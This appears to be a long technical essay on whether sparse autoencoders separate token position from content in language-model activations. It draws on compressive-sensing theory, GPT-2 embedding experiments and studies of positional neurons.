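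To prove that the code is unique, suppose two different codes with at most $k$ atoms each gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave at most $2k$ atoms that add up to zero. The others would have to cancel the atom with the largest amount. Each has a cosine of at most $\mu$ with that atom and an amount no larger, so cancelling it takes at least $1/\mu$ of them. Any set of atoms that adds up to zero therefore has at least $1 + 1/\mu$ members. If $2k < 1 + 1/\mu$, the two codes must be the same.

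With $\mu = 0.05$, the limit is 10.5, so the condition allows ten active atoms, but with $\mu = 0.99$ the limit is barely above 1 and only one atom is allowed. GPT-2's input needs two, one for the token and one for the position, which requires $\mu$ to be below 1/3. A dictionary with an atom for every index on a smooth position curve would easily exceed that value. For example, if the vector for position 41 lies almost halfway between those for 40 and 42, an equal mix of those two atoms gives nearly the same result as the atom for 41. Noise makes this worse, because two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so an error of 0.07 can be enough to confuse them.

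The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is too strict to cover many SAEs in practice. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, a survey, gives the Welch bound, a lower limit on $\mu$ for any dictionary of a given size. With one atom for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and for each of 128 positions, some pair among the 50,385 atoms must have a cosine of at least 0.036 in 768 dimensions. The guarantee therefore covers at most 14 active atoms, while SAEs on later layers often use 40 or more. Guarantees that hold for most combinations of atoms, rather than all of them, can allow more active atoms. According to *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets* (Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei, 2011), the number they allow can grow almost in proportion to the dimension, instead of at best with its square root.

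### Telling position from content without telling positions apart

A single pair of close atoms sets $\mu$ for the whole dictionary, so neighbouring positions would remove the guarantee even for content. Kuppinger and colleagues derive a limit for a dictionary with two parts, which could be position and content, that allows up to twice as many active atoms. This limit is no better than the original when the closest pair lies inside the more coherent part, and here that pair would probably be two neighbouring positions.

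A result from imaging fits the problem better. Radar and medical imaging often use a fine grid of possible locations, and neighbouring grid points then have almost identical atoms. Fannjiang and Liao (2011), in *Coherence-Pattern Guided Compressive Sensing with Unresolved Grids*, define the coherence band of an atom as all the atoms whose cosine with it exceeds a threshold $\eta$. Their algorithm picks the atom that best matches the signal, excludes the atoms around it, and looks for the next best match among the rest. They prove that it finds each active atom to within its band, however similar the atoms inside a band are. The bands of the active atoms must be well apart, and, if there is no noise,

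$$\eta\,(5k-4)\,\frac{x_{\max}}{x_{\min}} < 1,$$

where $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest amounts.

A token has only one absolute position, so two neighbouring position atoms never need to be active together. For one position atom and one content atom, $\eta$ must be below 1/6 if they are equally strong, or below 1/12 if one is twice as strong as the other. GPT-2's average cosine of about 0.05 between position and context vectors would meet both limits, while Llama 2's averages of 0.19 to 0.32 would meet neither. The comparison is rough because context vectors are not content atoms. Where the conditions hold, position can be separated from content even though neighbouring positions can't be separated from each other. The algorithm might recover only that a token is somewhere around index 40, and the range of possible positions could be wide if the position curve is very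 smooth.

Kutyniok makes a related point: splitting a signal into two parts does not require a unique code for each part. If the position part of an activation comes out right, it doesn't matter whether the code expresses it as atom 41 or as a mix of 40 and 42. The relevant quantity is the cluster coherence $\mu_c$, which comes from *Microlocal Analysis of the Geometric Separation Problem* (2010). To calculate it, one takes the position atoms that matter for the signal, adds up their absolute inner products with a single content atom, and finds the content atom with the largest sum. One then does the same with the roles reversed and keeps the larger result. If the chosen atoms miss a total amount $\delta$ of the two parts, the error in the recovered parts is at most

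$$\frac{2\delta}{1-2\mu_c}.$$

This formula includes the summed overlap between position atoms and a content atom, but not the similarity among position atoms. Five position atoms that each have an inner product of 0.05 with the same content atom give a sum of 0.25, and the error bound is then $4\delta$. With ten such atoms the sum is 0.5, and there is no bound.

All these results concern ideal recovery with a known dictionary. Kutyniok's result also requires knowing in advance which atoms belong to which part. An SAE starts without a known dictionary or labels for its parts, and its encoder is much simpler than these algorithms.

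### Learning the dictionary as well

A learned dictionary introduces a new ambiguity. At GPT-2's input, one can add any fixed vector to every token vector and subtract it from every position vector without changing any activation. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly with two atoms per token, so they are equally sparse. The shift leaves the differences between position vectors unchanged, and an SAE's bias can absorb it. But it changes the cosines between position and content vectors, so whether the two are orthogonal depends partly on the choice of origin. The averaging method fixes the origin by subtracting the global mean.

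Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove conditions under which two SAEs trained independently on the same data must learn nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. The proof requires the reconstruction error to be low and the atoms active for any two random inputs, taken together, to be nearly orthogonal. It also requires the atoms to occur in varied combinations, with amounts that vary freely within each combination.

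Position can violate every condition except the first. In GPT-2's input the amounts never vary, because each token vector and each position vector enters at full strength, and this makes the shift possible. Neighbouring position atoms count against near-orthogonality even though they never occur together, because two random inputs may come from indices 40 and 41. The requirement of varied combinations means that two random inputs must sometimes have no active atom in common, which is impossible if a latent that measures progress through the text is active on every token. Correlation between position and content also violates this requirement. If a word occurs only at index 1, no two inputs can share the atom for the word without also sharing the atom for index 1, so nothing in the data separates the word from its position.

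Violating the conditions removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that training will fail. Nelson and colleagues tested what happens in practice by training several SAEs on 768-dimensional data they generated from 4,096 known atoms. They measured agreement between two SAEs as the number of matched latents active in both, divided by the number active in either. Agreement was only 0.11 for standard TopK SAEs, partly because the data contained negative amounts, which TopK cannot represent. Allowing negative amounts raised agreement to 0.49. Keeping those dictionaries but calculating the codes with a better algorithm raised it to 0.91, so the simple encoder caused much of the remaining disagreement.

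On activations from Pythia-160M, agreement between TopK SAEs was 0.40, although their matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81. Two SAEs can therefore have fairly similar dictionaries and still encode the same token differently. Nelson and colleagues also prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. A more powerful encoder, which had nearly solved the problem on the synthetic data, slightly reduced agreement on Pythia.

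Other theorems cover cases that are further from position and content. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that SAEs can fully recover the true features when these are so rare that almost every input has only one. A token always has both an identity and a position, so it never meets this condition unless each pair counts as a single feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that sparse, incoherent features are identifiable, as the smallest set that explains the data, even when their number is unknown. That criterion would favour separate atoms for position and content, since there are far fewer of them than there are pairs. In SAE training, however, the designer fixes the dictionary size in advance, and the objective rewards using few latents at a time rather than having few in total.

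### The pull towards joint latents

The standard example is a red triangle, which an SAE can represent with two latents, "red" and "triangle", or with a single latent for "red triangle". If two factors often occur together, a latent for the combination reduces the number of active latents. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) credit this argument to Wattenberg and Viégas. *Tree SAE* (2026) adds that the reconstruction can be just as good. By the same logic, one latent for "*court* at index 5" is sparser than one for *court* plus one for index 5.

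The benefit of combining two parts into a joint latent depends on the sparsity rule. With an L1 penalty and unit-length atoms, two orthogonal parts of lengths $a$ and $b$ add $a + b$ to the penalty as separate latents but only $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ as a joint one. The joint latent reduces the penalty by 29% if the parts are equally long and by 9% if one is ten times as long as the other, so a small position component gives little reason for a joint latent. A penalty on the number of active latents ignores length, so the count falls from two to one in either case. TopK has no penalty, so a joint latent helps only if filling the freed slot with another latent improves the reconstruction.

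A joint latent can also carry information that the sum does not. *PolySAE* (2026) points out that a linear decoder can represent a word like "Starbucks" either with a separate latent for the company or by adding "star" and "coffee", which would look the same as a text that merely mentions both. If a model's representation of *court* at index 5 contains more than the sum of its content and position parts, a joint latent improves the reconstruction as well as the sparsity.

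The number of combinations works against joint latents:

| Factors | Separate atoms | Joint atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 2 shapes | 5 | 6 |
| 2 halves of a text, 1,000 topics | 1,002 | 2,000 |
| 10 bands of positions, 50,257 tokens | 50,267 | 502,570 |
| 128 positions, 50,257 tokens | 50,385 | 6,432,896 |

The first row comes from *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it to argue that a larger SAE easily has room for the joint latents. But in the last row, an SAE with 65,536 latents has room for all the separate atoms and only 1% of the joint ones. Larger SAEs can overcome this limit, since the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million latents.

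Frequency matters as much as the total. Suppose there are 128 positions and a word makes up 1% of the tokens at each one. A latent for one position is useful on one token in 128, while a latent for that word at that position is useful on one in 12,800. If half of all texts instead had the word at that position, as with a standard opening, the joint latent would be useful on one token in 256. A dictionary should therefore learn separate latents when it is small and position and content are fine-grained and nearly independent. It should learn joint latents for a few frequent pairs, for coarse factors such as "early in the text" and a topic, and wherever the model represents more than the sum of position and content.

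*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* shows that SAEs tend to learn joint latents when little in the setup discourages them. Each input had one of two features from a first set (like colours) and one of two from a second set (like shapes). A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, and SAEs with an L1 penalty learned to reconstruct the compressed vectors. When the features' strengths were perfectly correlated, only one of five SAEs at a typical setting found any original feature, and the others had latents mostly for pairs. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Showing the features alone in 75% of inputs helped, but not reliably. A penalty on similar atoms did not reliably help either.

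The experiment is weaker evidence about position than it may seem. Separate and joint dictionaries needed the same number of atoms, because two plus two equals two times two. Commenters also objected that the SAE was trained only on points in a plane, and that those points gave no reason to treat the original features as the true ones. The data varied most along the diagonals, where the pairs lay. The experimenter accepted this criticism for the dataset with correlated strengths. Another commenter pointed to an earlier experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings recovered the original features.

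### Absorption: a joint latent without extra capacity

Feature absorption is harder to prevent because it needs no additional latents. Martin-Linares and Ling, citing Chanin and colleagues (2024), describe it as a general latent that stops activating wherever a more specific latent can replace it. In a common example, an SAE has one latent for women's names and another for "Lily". Both should be active on the word "Lily", but the SAE can activate only one of them if it adds the direction for women's names to the "Lily" atom. The general latent then represents women's names except "Lily".

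Position seems vulnerable to the same effect. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for the first few tokens and another for *Dear*, in a collection of letters where *Dear* almost always comes first. The atom for *Dear* could absorb the direction for early positions, and the position latent would then not activate on *Dear* at the start of a letter. Its average activation would still be highest near the start, so it would look like a slightly noisy position latent. The *Dear* latent would look like an ordinary word latent. Extra capacity does not prevent this, since the dictionary needs two latents with or without absorption. Independence between word and position does prevent it, because if *Dear* were equally common at every index, its atom could not include a direction for early positions without causing errors later in the text.

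### What the training objective leaves out about order

The SAE objective also ignores the order of tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make this precise by treating the objective as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty is the same as finding the most probable codes, if the penalty stands for the negative logarithm of a prior probability. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

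$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\bigl(-\lambda R(z_t)\bigr),$$

where $z_t$ is the code of token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. The same expression applies to every token, so the prior treats codes as independent and identically distributed over time. Shuffling all the tokens in the training data would leave the objective unchanged.

Position strongly violates this prior, because index 41 always follows index 40. But the prior is only a starting assumption, and the SAE computes each code from an activation, so similar neighbouring activations can have similar codes. The proposition shows that the objective does not reward continuity between tokens, but it does not rule out an SAE learning a position latent. The argument is also looser for BatchTopK, because the tokens in a batch share one budget of active latents.

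If the codes have the same prior at every position, so does the number of active latents, and Lubana and colleagues conclude that SAEs assume roughly constant sparsity over time. TopK enforces this exactly, while L1 and JumpReLU still let the number vary with the activations. The researchers found that activations become more varied later in a text in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated the number of dimensions in use at each index as the inverse of the average squared cosine between activations from different texts. The estimate rose steadily with the index, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. A fixed number of active latents could therefore be more than enough at the start of a text but limiting later on. Some of the rise may come from position itself, because the calculation does not subtract the mean. If the activations at early indices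 share a large position vector, they will look alike even when their content differs.

Another proposition describes what happens when the SAE uses too few latents at a time. Suppose activations near some point lie on a smooth curved surface with $m$ dimensions, and the SAE uses $K < m$ latents for each activation. (The paper's main text also includes $K = m$, but the proof does not.) A fixed set of $K$ atoms can only produce a flat region of $K$ dimensions, which cannot cover a patch of $m$ dimensions. If the reconstruction error is low, the SAE must therefore switch to a different set of latents somewhere near that point. Two almost identical activations can then have different active latents, so their codes no longer show that they were neighbours.

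The proposition applies to position and content together when they vary in more directions than the sparsity budget allows. It does not directly apply to a position curve by itself, which has only one dimension, but curvature has a similar effect on position alone. Suppose 512 positions are evenly spaced around a circle. If the SAE can use only one latent per token and must keep the squared error below 1%, it needs 32 atoms, each covering a band of 16 positions. At the edge of a band, one latent switches off and another switches on, even though the position vector has barely changed. With two latents per token, three evenly spaced atoms reconstruct every position exactly, and each is active for about two thirds of the positions. The same smooth signal can thus appear as many narrow position latents or a few broad ones, depending on the sparsity budget. To address these problems, Lubana and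 colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens.

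## A test with known inputs: GPT-2's embeddings

Position violates most of the conditions under which theory guarantees a unique sparse code, so only experiments can show what a trained SAE does with it. In most layers of a model, nobody knows the correct decomposition, but GPT-2's input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector that anyone can look up. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal note on a few days' work, Chughtai and Lau used these known vectors to find out which latents of an existing SAE respond to the token and which to the position. This is about the easiest case, and they do not expect the same result in later layers, where attention mixes the two.

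### Running every possible input

The SAE is from a set described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), with one SAE for each of the model's 12 layers. Bloom trained them with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of web text. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still calls them the de facto reference release for GPT-2 small. The SAE at the input has 24,576 latents, 32 for each of the 768 dimensions. Its training texts were 128 tokens long, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents.

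There are about 6.4 million combinations of a token and a position, few enough to run them all through the SAE. These include *Dear* at every position, so a latent for *Dear* cannot be mistaken for a latent for the first position, as it might be in natural text.

The SAE reconstructs its inputs well. Bloom reports that it explains 99.15% of their variance, and that GPT-2's loss rises only from 3.3 to 3.32 when the reconstructions replace the real vectors. (A commenter pointed out that the variance formula did not subtract the mean, which inflates the percentage. Bloom corrected it for two other layers and got very similar values.)

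The SAE does not, however, recover GPT-2's two tables. Each input is the sum of two vectors, but an average of 12.24 latents are active per token according to Bloom's table, or 5 according to the summary of the same post. The SAE also has fewer latents than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot have one for every token, and many of its content latents must respond to several. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives examples from GPT-2 small's layer 0, where a latent for "commenting" also responds to "commented" and "comments", and one for "Parks" also responds to "parking" and "Recreation". The SAE could still separate position from content, because splitting a vector into two parts does not require finding the right latents for each part.

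### About fifty position latents

To find latents that respond to position, Chughtai and Lau gave each latent $i$ a position score,

$$p_i = \max_t \; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} f_i(x,t),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $f_i(x,t)$ is the latent's activation for token $x$ at position $t$. The formula averages the activation over all tokens at each position and takes the largest of these averages. The scores fell off steeply, and only about 50 of the 24,576 latents seemed to be positional. The note gives no exact cut-off.

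At any given position, each of these latents had nearly the same activation for every token, and together they covered all 128 positions. The first few positions had latents of their own, sometimes several, and these fired more strongly than the rest. Each of the other latents covered a range of positions, as expected when neighbouring position vectors are nearly identical. GPT-2's position vectors are further apart at the start of the text, which fits the extra latents there.

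Each range has a simple origin. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, a position latent's value rises and falls with position almost like a sine wave, and only one crest within the 128 positions rises above zero. Suppose the value at position $t$ is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (t-40)}{128}\right) - 0.9 .$$

This is positive only from position 31 to position 49, so the latent fires on 19 positions and peaks at 40. A constant smaller than 0.9 would widen the range.

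For a fixed token, Chughtai and Lau generally found that some latents activated steadily at every position, while the position latents showed weaker bumps. They first described position and content latents as "entirely disjoint" and later changed this to "(almost) entirely disjoint".

The geometry of the input suggests why an SAE can come close to a clean separation here but not reach it. The encoder gives each latent a vector $w$ and a bias $b$, and computes

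$$w \cdot e(x) + w \cdot p_t + b$$

before setting negative values to zero. A content latent ignores position if $w \cdot p_t$ is the same at all 128 positions. Song and Zhong estimated that GPT-2's position vectors occupy only about a dozen dimensions, so $w$ can be orthogonal to all of these and still have some 750 dimensions for telling tokens apart. A position latent has a harder task, because $w \cdot e(x)$ would have to be the same for all 50,257 tokens. If the token vectors vary along all 768 dimensions, as seems likely, no nonzero $w$ achieves this. Some variation between tokens is then unavoidable in a position latent, and Chughtai and Lau did find a small amount.

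Chughtai and Lau caution that an accurate label for every position latent still leaves out how the position vectors are arranged. One cannot tell from the labels "positions 31 to 49" and "positions 45 to 66" that the two latents' directions are neighbours on a smooth curve without comparing the directions themselves. They also predict that the number of position latents will change in a regular way as SAEs get wider, and they suggest position embeddings as a test case for studying how latents split.

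### Failure beyond the training length

GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, but the SAE was trained on only the first 128 positions. This limit caused confusion soon after the release, when a commenter evaluated two of Bloom's other SAEs with different code and measured a much higher loss. The commenter then found preliminary evidence that the SAEs perform much worse on texts longer than those used in training.

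Chughtai and Lau could see the failure at the input layer, where position latents that had each marked one range fired again at much later positions, beyond position 128. In the cosine example above, the wave that peaks at position 40 similarly peaks again at 168, so the SAE would add the atom for position 40 to its reconstruction of a token at position 168. GPT-2's real position curve may not repeat so exactly.

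The activations of content latents, stable up to the training length, also became noisy after it, and some latents fired on the wrong tokens. A latent for arrows such as "->" fired on the word piece "leep" late in the text. The encoder formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the latent's bias is −1, and its token term $w \cdot e(x)$ is 3 for an arrow and 0.5 for "leep". As long as the position term is close to 0, the latent has an activation of about 2 on arrows and stays off on "leep". Training keeps the position term small at the 128 positions it covers, but nothing constrains it at the other 896. If it reaches 0.8 at position 600, the total for "leep" is 0.3, and the latent fires.

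The reconstruction error at late positions was much larger than that of a random vector of similar length. This is a very low bar. A random vector $r$ in 768 dimensions is almost orthogonal to the input $h$, so if the two are equally long,

$$\lVert h - r \rVert^2 \approx \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2 = 2\,\lVert h \rVert^2 .$$

An SAE that always output zero would have an error of $\lVert h \rVert^2$. For its error to exceed the random vector's, a reconstruction must be longer than the input or point partly away from it. Latents that fire by mistake can cause this, because each one adds its atom to the reconstruction.

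Chughtai and Lau attribute this failure to the position embeddings, and at this layer that explanation is secure. The same token at positions 40 and 600 gives two inputs that differ only by $p_{600} - p_{40}$, so only this difference can explain why the SAE handles one and not the other. SAEs from the same release also fail beyond 128 tokens in deeper layers, but activations there depend on all the preceding text, so position embeddings may be only part of the cause.

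They argue that the failure matters little in practice because recent models no longer use learned absolute embeddings, and SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, do not seem to have the problem. This is plausible, because a longer text does not add unfamiliar position vectors to a rotary model's residual stream at the input. They also suspect that some further training on longer texts would repair the GPT-2 SAE.

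A larger test supports them. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, a rotary model, on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. They evaluated the SAEs on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, which is the same ratio as between GPT-2's maximum and Bloom's 128. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. Part of this small change may come from the documents, which come from a long-text benchmark and differ from the training data in more than length.

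But the reply covers only the failure on long texts. Rotary models develop position vectors in later layers, and an SAE can reconstruct those activations accurately at any length while still mixing position and content in the same latents.

### What a count of position latents can miss

The fifty position latents show that the SAE largely represents position separately from content, but the remaining latents, more than 24,000, may not all be free of position. About a fifth of those never fire, and any of the others could be conjunctive.

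*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes two dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, which together reproduce GPT-2's attention patterns. One reader worried in a comment that such dictionaries would learn latents that mix position and meaning, and proposed a more direct check, which was to calculate how much of each latent's variance position explains. If the result was close to either 0% or 100% for every latent, the reader would consider position and meaning well separated, but still expected that turning position into latents would make position harder to interpret.

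This is the position share, which for a latent with activation $f(x,t)$ is

$$S_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\bigl(\bar f(t)\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}_{x,t}\bigl(f(x,t)\bigr)},$$

where $\bar f(t)$ is the latent's average over all tokens at position $t$. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a similar measure for individual neurons. It divides the tokens into two groups according to a yes-or-no property and calculates how much the variance falls within the groups. The position share does the same with one group for each position.

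The token share is the same ratio with token and position swapped. The interaction between token and position accounts for the rest.

Consider a tiny model with four tokens and four positions, and a latent that fires at 16 for token A at position 2 and is 0 everywhere else:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
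| Token B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position average | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overall mean is 1, and the mean of the squares is 256/16 = 16, so the total variance is 15. The position averages are 0, 4, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3, so the position share is 3/15, or 20%. The token share is also 20%, and the interaction makes up the other 60%.

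Other latents on the same grid show how the measures differ:

| The latent's activation | Position score | Position share | Token share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for every token at position 2 | 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 for token A at every position | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 for token A at position 2 only | 4 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 for token A, plus 4 at position 2 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
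| 4 for A at 1, B at 2, C at 3 and D at 4 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On a grid this small, the conjunctive latent in the third row has the same position score as the pure position latent in the first. The latent in the last row has the same position score and position share as a pure token latent, even though its activation depends entirely on which token is at which position.

With GPT-2's full vocabulary, the conjunctive latent scores close to zero. If it fires at 16 for one token at one position, its average at that position is 16/50,257, or about 0.0003. A latent that fires at only 1 for every token at that position scores more than 3,000 times higher. Chughtai and Lau's list of about 50 latents would therefore leave out almost any latent that fires for only one token at one position.

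The position share does not help either. For a latent that fires in one cell of a grid with $n$ tokens and $m$ positions, the three parts are

$$S_{\text{pos}} = \frac{m-1}{nm-1}, \qquad S_{\text{tok}} = \frac{n-1}{nm-1}, \qquad S_{\text{int}} = \frac{(n-1)(m-1)}{nm-1}.$$

With 50,257 tokens and 128 positions, the position share is 0.002%, low enough to pass the commenter's check. The token share is 0.8% and the interaction share is 99.2%.

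The plots of steady content latents are better evidence, but Chughtai and Lau's selection method favours latents whose activation doesn't depend on position. They ranked the latents for each token by average activation over all positions. A latent that fires at only one of 128 positions, with an activation of 16, averages 0.125, so it ranks below a latent with an activation of 1 at every position.

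The token share would be more informative. At GPT-2's input, a latent that ignores position has a token share of 100%, so a latent with a low token share and a low position share is conjunctive. In deeper layers, both shares could also be low because the latent responds to the surrounding text. Calculating the token share requires only the activations that Chughtai and Lau had already produced.

### How a sum produces a conjunction

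It may seem that an SAE could not learn such a latent here, because GPT-2 only adds the two vectors and has not yet combined them in any other way. But the encoder applies a threshold to the sum, and a threshold is enough. Suppose that the term $w \cdot e(x)$ is 20 for *court* and 0 for other tokens, that $w \cdot p_t$ is 20 at position 5 and 0 elsewhere, and that the bias is −24. The encoder then computes:

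| | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| *court* at position 5 | 20 + 20 − 24 = 16 | 16 |
| *court* at another position | 20 + 0 − 24 = −4 | 0 |
| another token at position 5 | 0 + 20 − 24 = −4 | 0 |
| another token at another position | 0 + 0 − 24 = −24 | 0 |

With a bias of −4, the same latent would fire at 16 when one property is present and at 36 when both are. The bias alone determines whether the latent requires both properties or responds to either.

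Newer SAEs can do this without a bias. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. A JumpReLU latent outputs 0 unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. If the threshold is 10 and *court* and position 5 contribute 8 each, either one alone gives 0 and the two together give 16.

A conjunctive latent at GPT-2's input would come from the SAE, because the model has not yet bound the word to its position. In a later layer, the same activation pattern could come from the SAE's threshold or from a combination that the model represents.

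Whether training produces many such latents is a separate question. One known cause of mixing is too tight a limit on active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for a simple SAE that can activate only one latent at a time, on data with two features at right angles. If the features are a content direction and a position direction, each of length one, a latent that points exactly along the content direction captures half of the squared length of an input that contains both. Tilting the latent 10 degrees towards the position direction raises this to 67%. The tilt loses only 3% on an input that contains content alone, and such inputs never occur in GPT-2's embeddings, because every token has a position. The pressure to mix features is much weaker in Bloom's SAE, because it uses several latents for an input with two parts.

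An SAE is also less likely to mix position and content when the two are independent. In an experiment with four orthogonal features, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that an SAE with four latents learned exactly one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE showed absorption. Most words in web text are probably about as likely at position 60 as at position 70, so an SAE would gain little from learning a conjunction of word and position there. But certain words and symbols are much more common at the start of a text, so if GPT-2's SAE has conjunctive latents, they most likely involve the first few positions.

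## Position latents and neurons in deeper layers

The position part of a GPT-2 activation can be looked up only at the input layer, where the activation is the sum of two known vectors. A vector in layer 5 depends on all the text before it. To find position there, researchers record the positions at which a unit is active in many texts and infer from the pattern what the unit responds to. They studied the model's own neurons this way before they studied SAE latents.

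### Positional neurons

A neuron is one hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It computes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to the result. It works much like an SAE latent, except that it is part of the model itself.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and absolute position embeddings. An inactive OPT neuron outputs exactly zero, so at any token a neuron is either on or off. While counting neurons that never fired, the researchers noticed some that fired only at the first few positions, whatever the text was. They then searched for such neurons systematically by calculating the mutual information between firing and position:

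$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t \log\frac{r_t}{r} + (1-r_t)\log\frac{1-r_t}{1-r}\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is how often the neuron fires at position $t$, $r$ is how often it fires overall, and $T$ is 2,048. The score is zero for a neuron that fires equally often everywhere. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05. Some invented neurons show what this threshold lets through, using natural logarithms:

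| The neuron fires on | Score | Counts as positional |
|---|---|---|
| every token in one half of the text, none in the other | 0.69 | yes |
| 20% of tokens in the first half, 50% in the second | 0.051 | yes |
| every token at the first 17 positions, none later | 0.048 | no |
| every token at a single position | 0.004 | no |

The neuron that fires on 20% of tokens at some positions and 50% at others passes the test, although knowing the position removes only about 8% of the uncertainty about whether it fires. The neuron that fires at exactly the first 17 positions fails, although position completely determines whether it fires. Some of the neurons that prompted the search may therefore have failed the test.

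The strongest positional neurons fired at every position within certain ranges and nowhere else, whether the text was Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems or computer code. These kinds of text have little in common at any given position, so content can hardly explain the pattern. Some neurons switched on or off once, at a particular position, while others, which Voita and colleagues call oscillatory, switched on and off repeatedly along the text.

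The second layer of the smallest model had ten strong oscillatory neurons. Their ranges were similar but shifted, and all ten were needed to cover every position. The SAE at GPT-2's input has fifty position latents that cover the 128 positions it was trained on in a similar way. An oscillatory neuron alone cannot distinguish one of its ranges from the next, but a neuron that switches on only once can help tell them apart. With both types, a model can determine absolute position fairly accurately.

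The paper's charts show every positional neuron in each layer, but the main text gives a number only for these ten. Oscillatory neurons were the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters and were absent from larger ones, which had neurons with broader patterns. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position. Larger models may instead still represent it precisely, but along directions that don't match any single neuron, which a test of individual neurons would miss.

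The researchers also trained two new models of the smallest size, one with position encodings and one without. The one without also developed strong positional neurons, but none were oscillatory, so it probably represented position more coarsely. In the model with encodings, oscillatory neurons appeared only late in training, between 150,000 and 300,000 batches.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* applied the same test to GPT-2 models and found similar neurons, concentrated in the first three layers. It compared models trained from five random starting points and looked for neurons that consistently fire on the same inputs in all of them. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized model met its standard, and position neurons were one of the recurring families. The paper shows about twenty position neurons but does not state a total. Because they recur across models, they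 are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It is less clear why GPT-2 needs them, since, as the paper points out, the position embeddings could have supplied the same information directly.

Neurons also provide some evidence that models separate position from content without the help of an SAE. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that each detect a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word such as "school", "School" and "schools". They counted a neuron only if it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of its tokens and on little else, so whether it fires can hardly depend on position. These neurons respond almost purely to content, while others respond almost purely to position.

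This does not show that the rest are equally pure. A neuron that fires for "school" only in the first hundred tokens would fail the token test because it misses most occurrences of the word, and the position test because it rarely fires.

### Neurons with one main job

Researchers largely turned from neurons to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that this impression was wrong or exaggerated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Neurons in this model can activate positively or negatively,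 and each sign counts as a pole. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

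Position is not among the main findings of either work. Cammarata's summary covers concepts such as cars, dogs and the *Titanic*, and Shone and Dunlap's covers concepts, layers and the recall of facts. Their results also leave open whether neurons mix position with content. A neuron that fires for bridges only early in a text, like the bridge latent in the earlier example, has one main function by most standards and adds one concept to the stream whenever it fires, even though its firing also depends on position.

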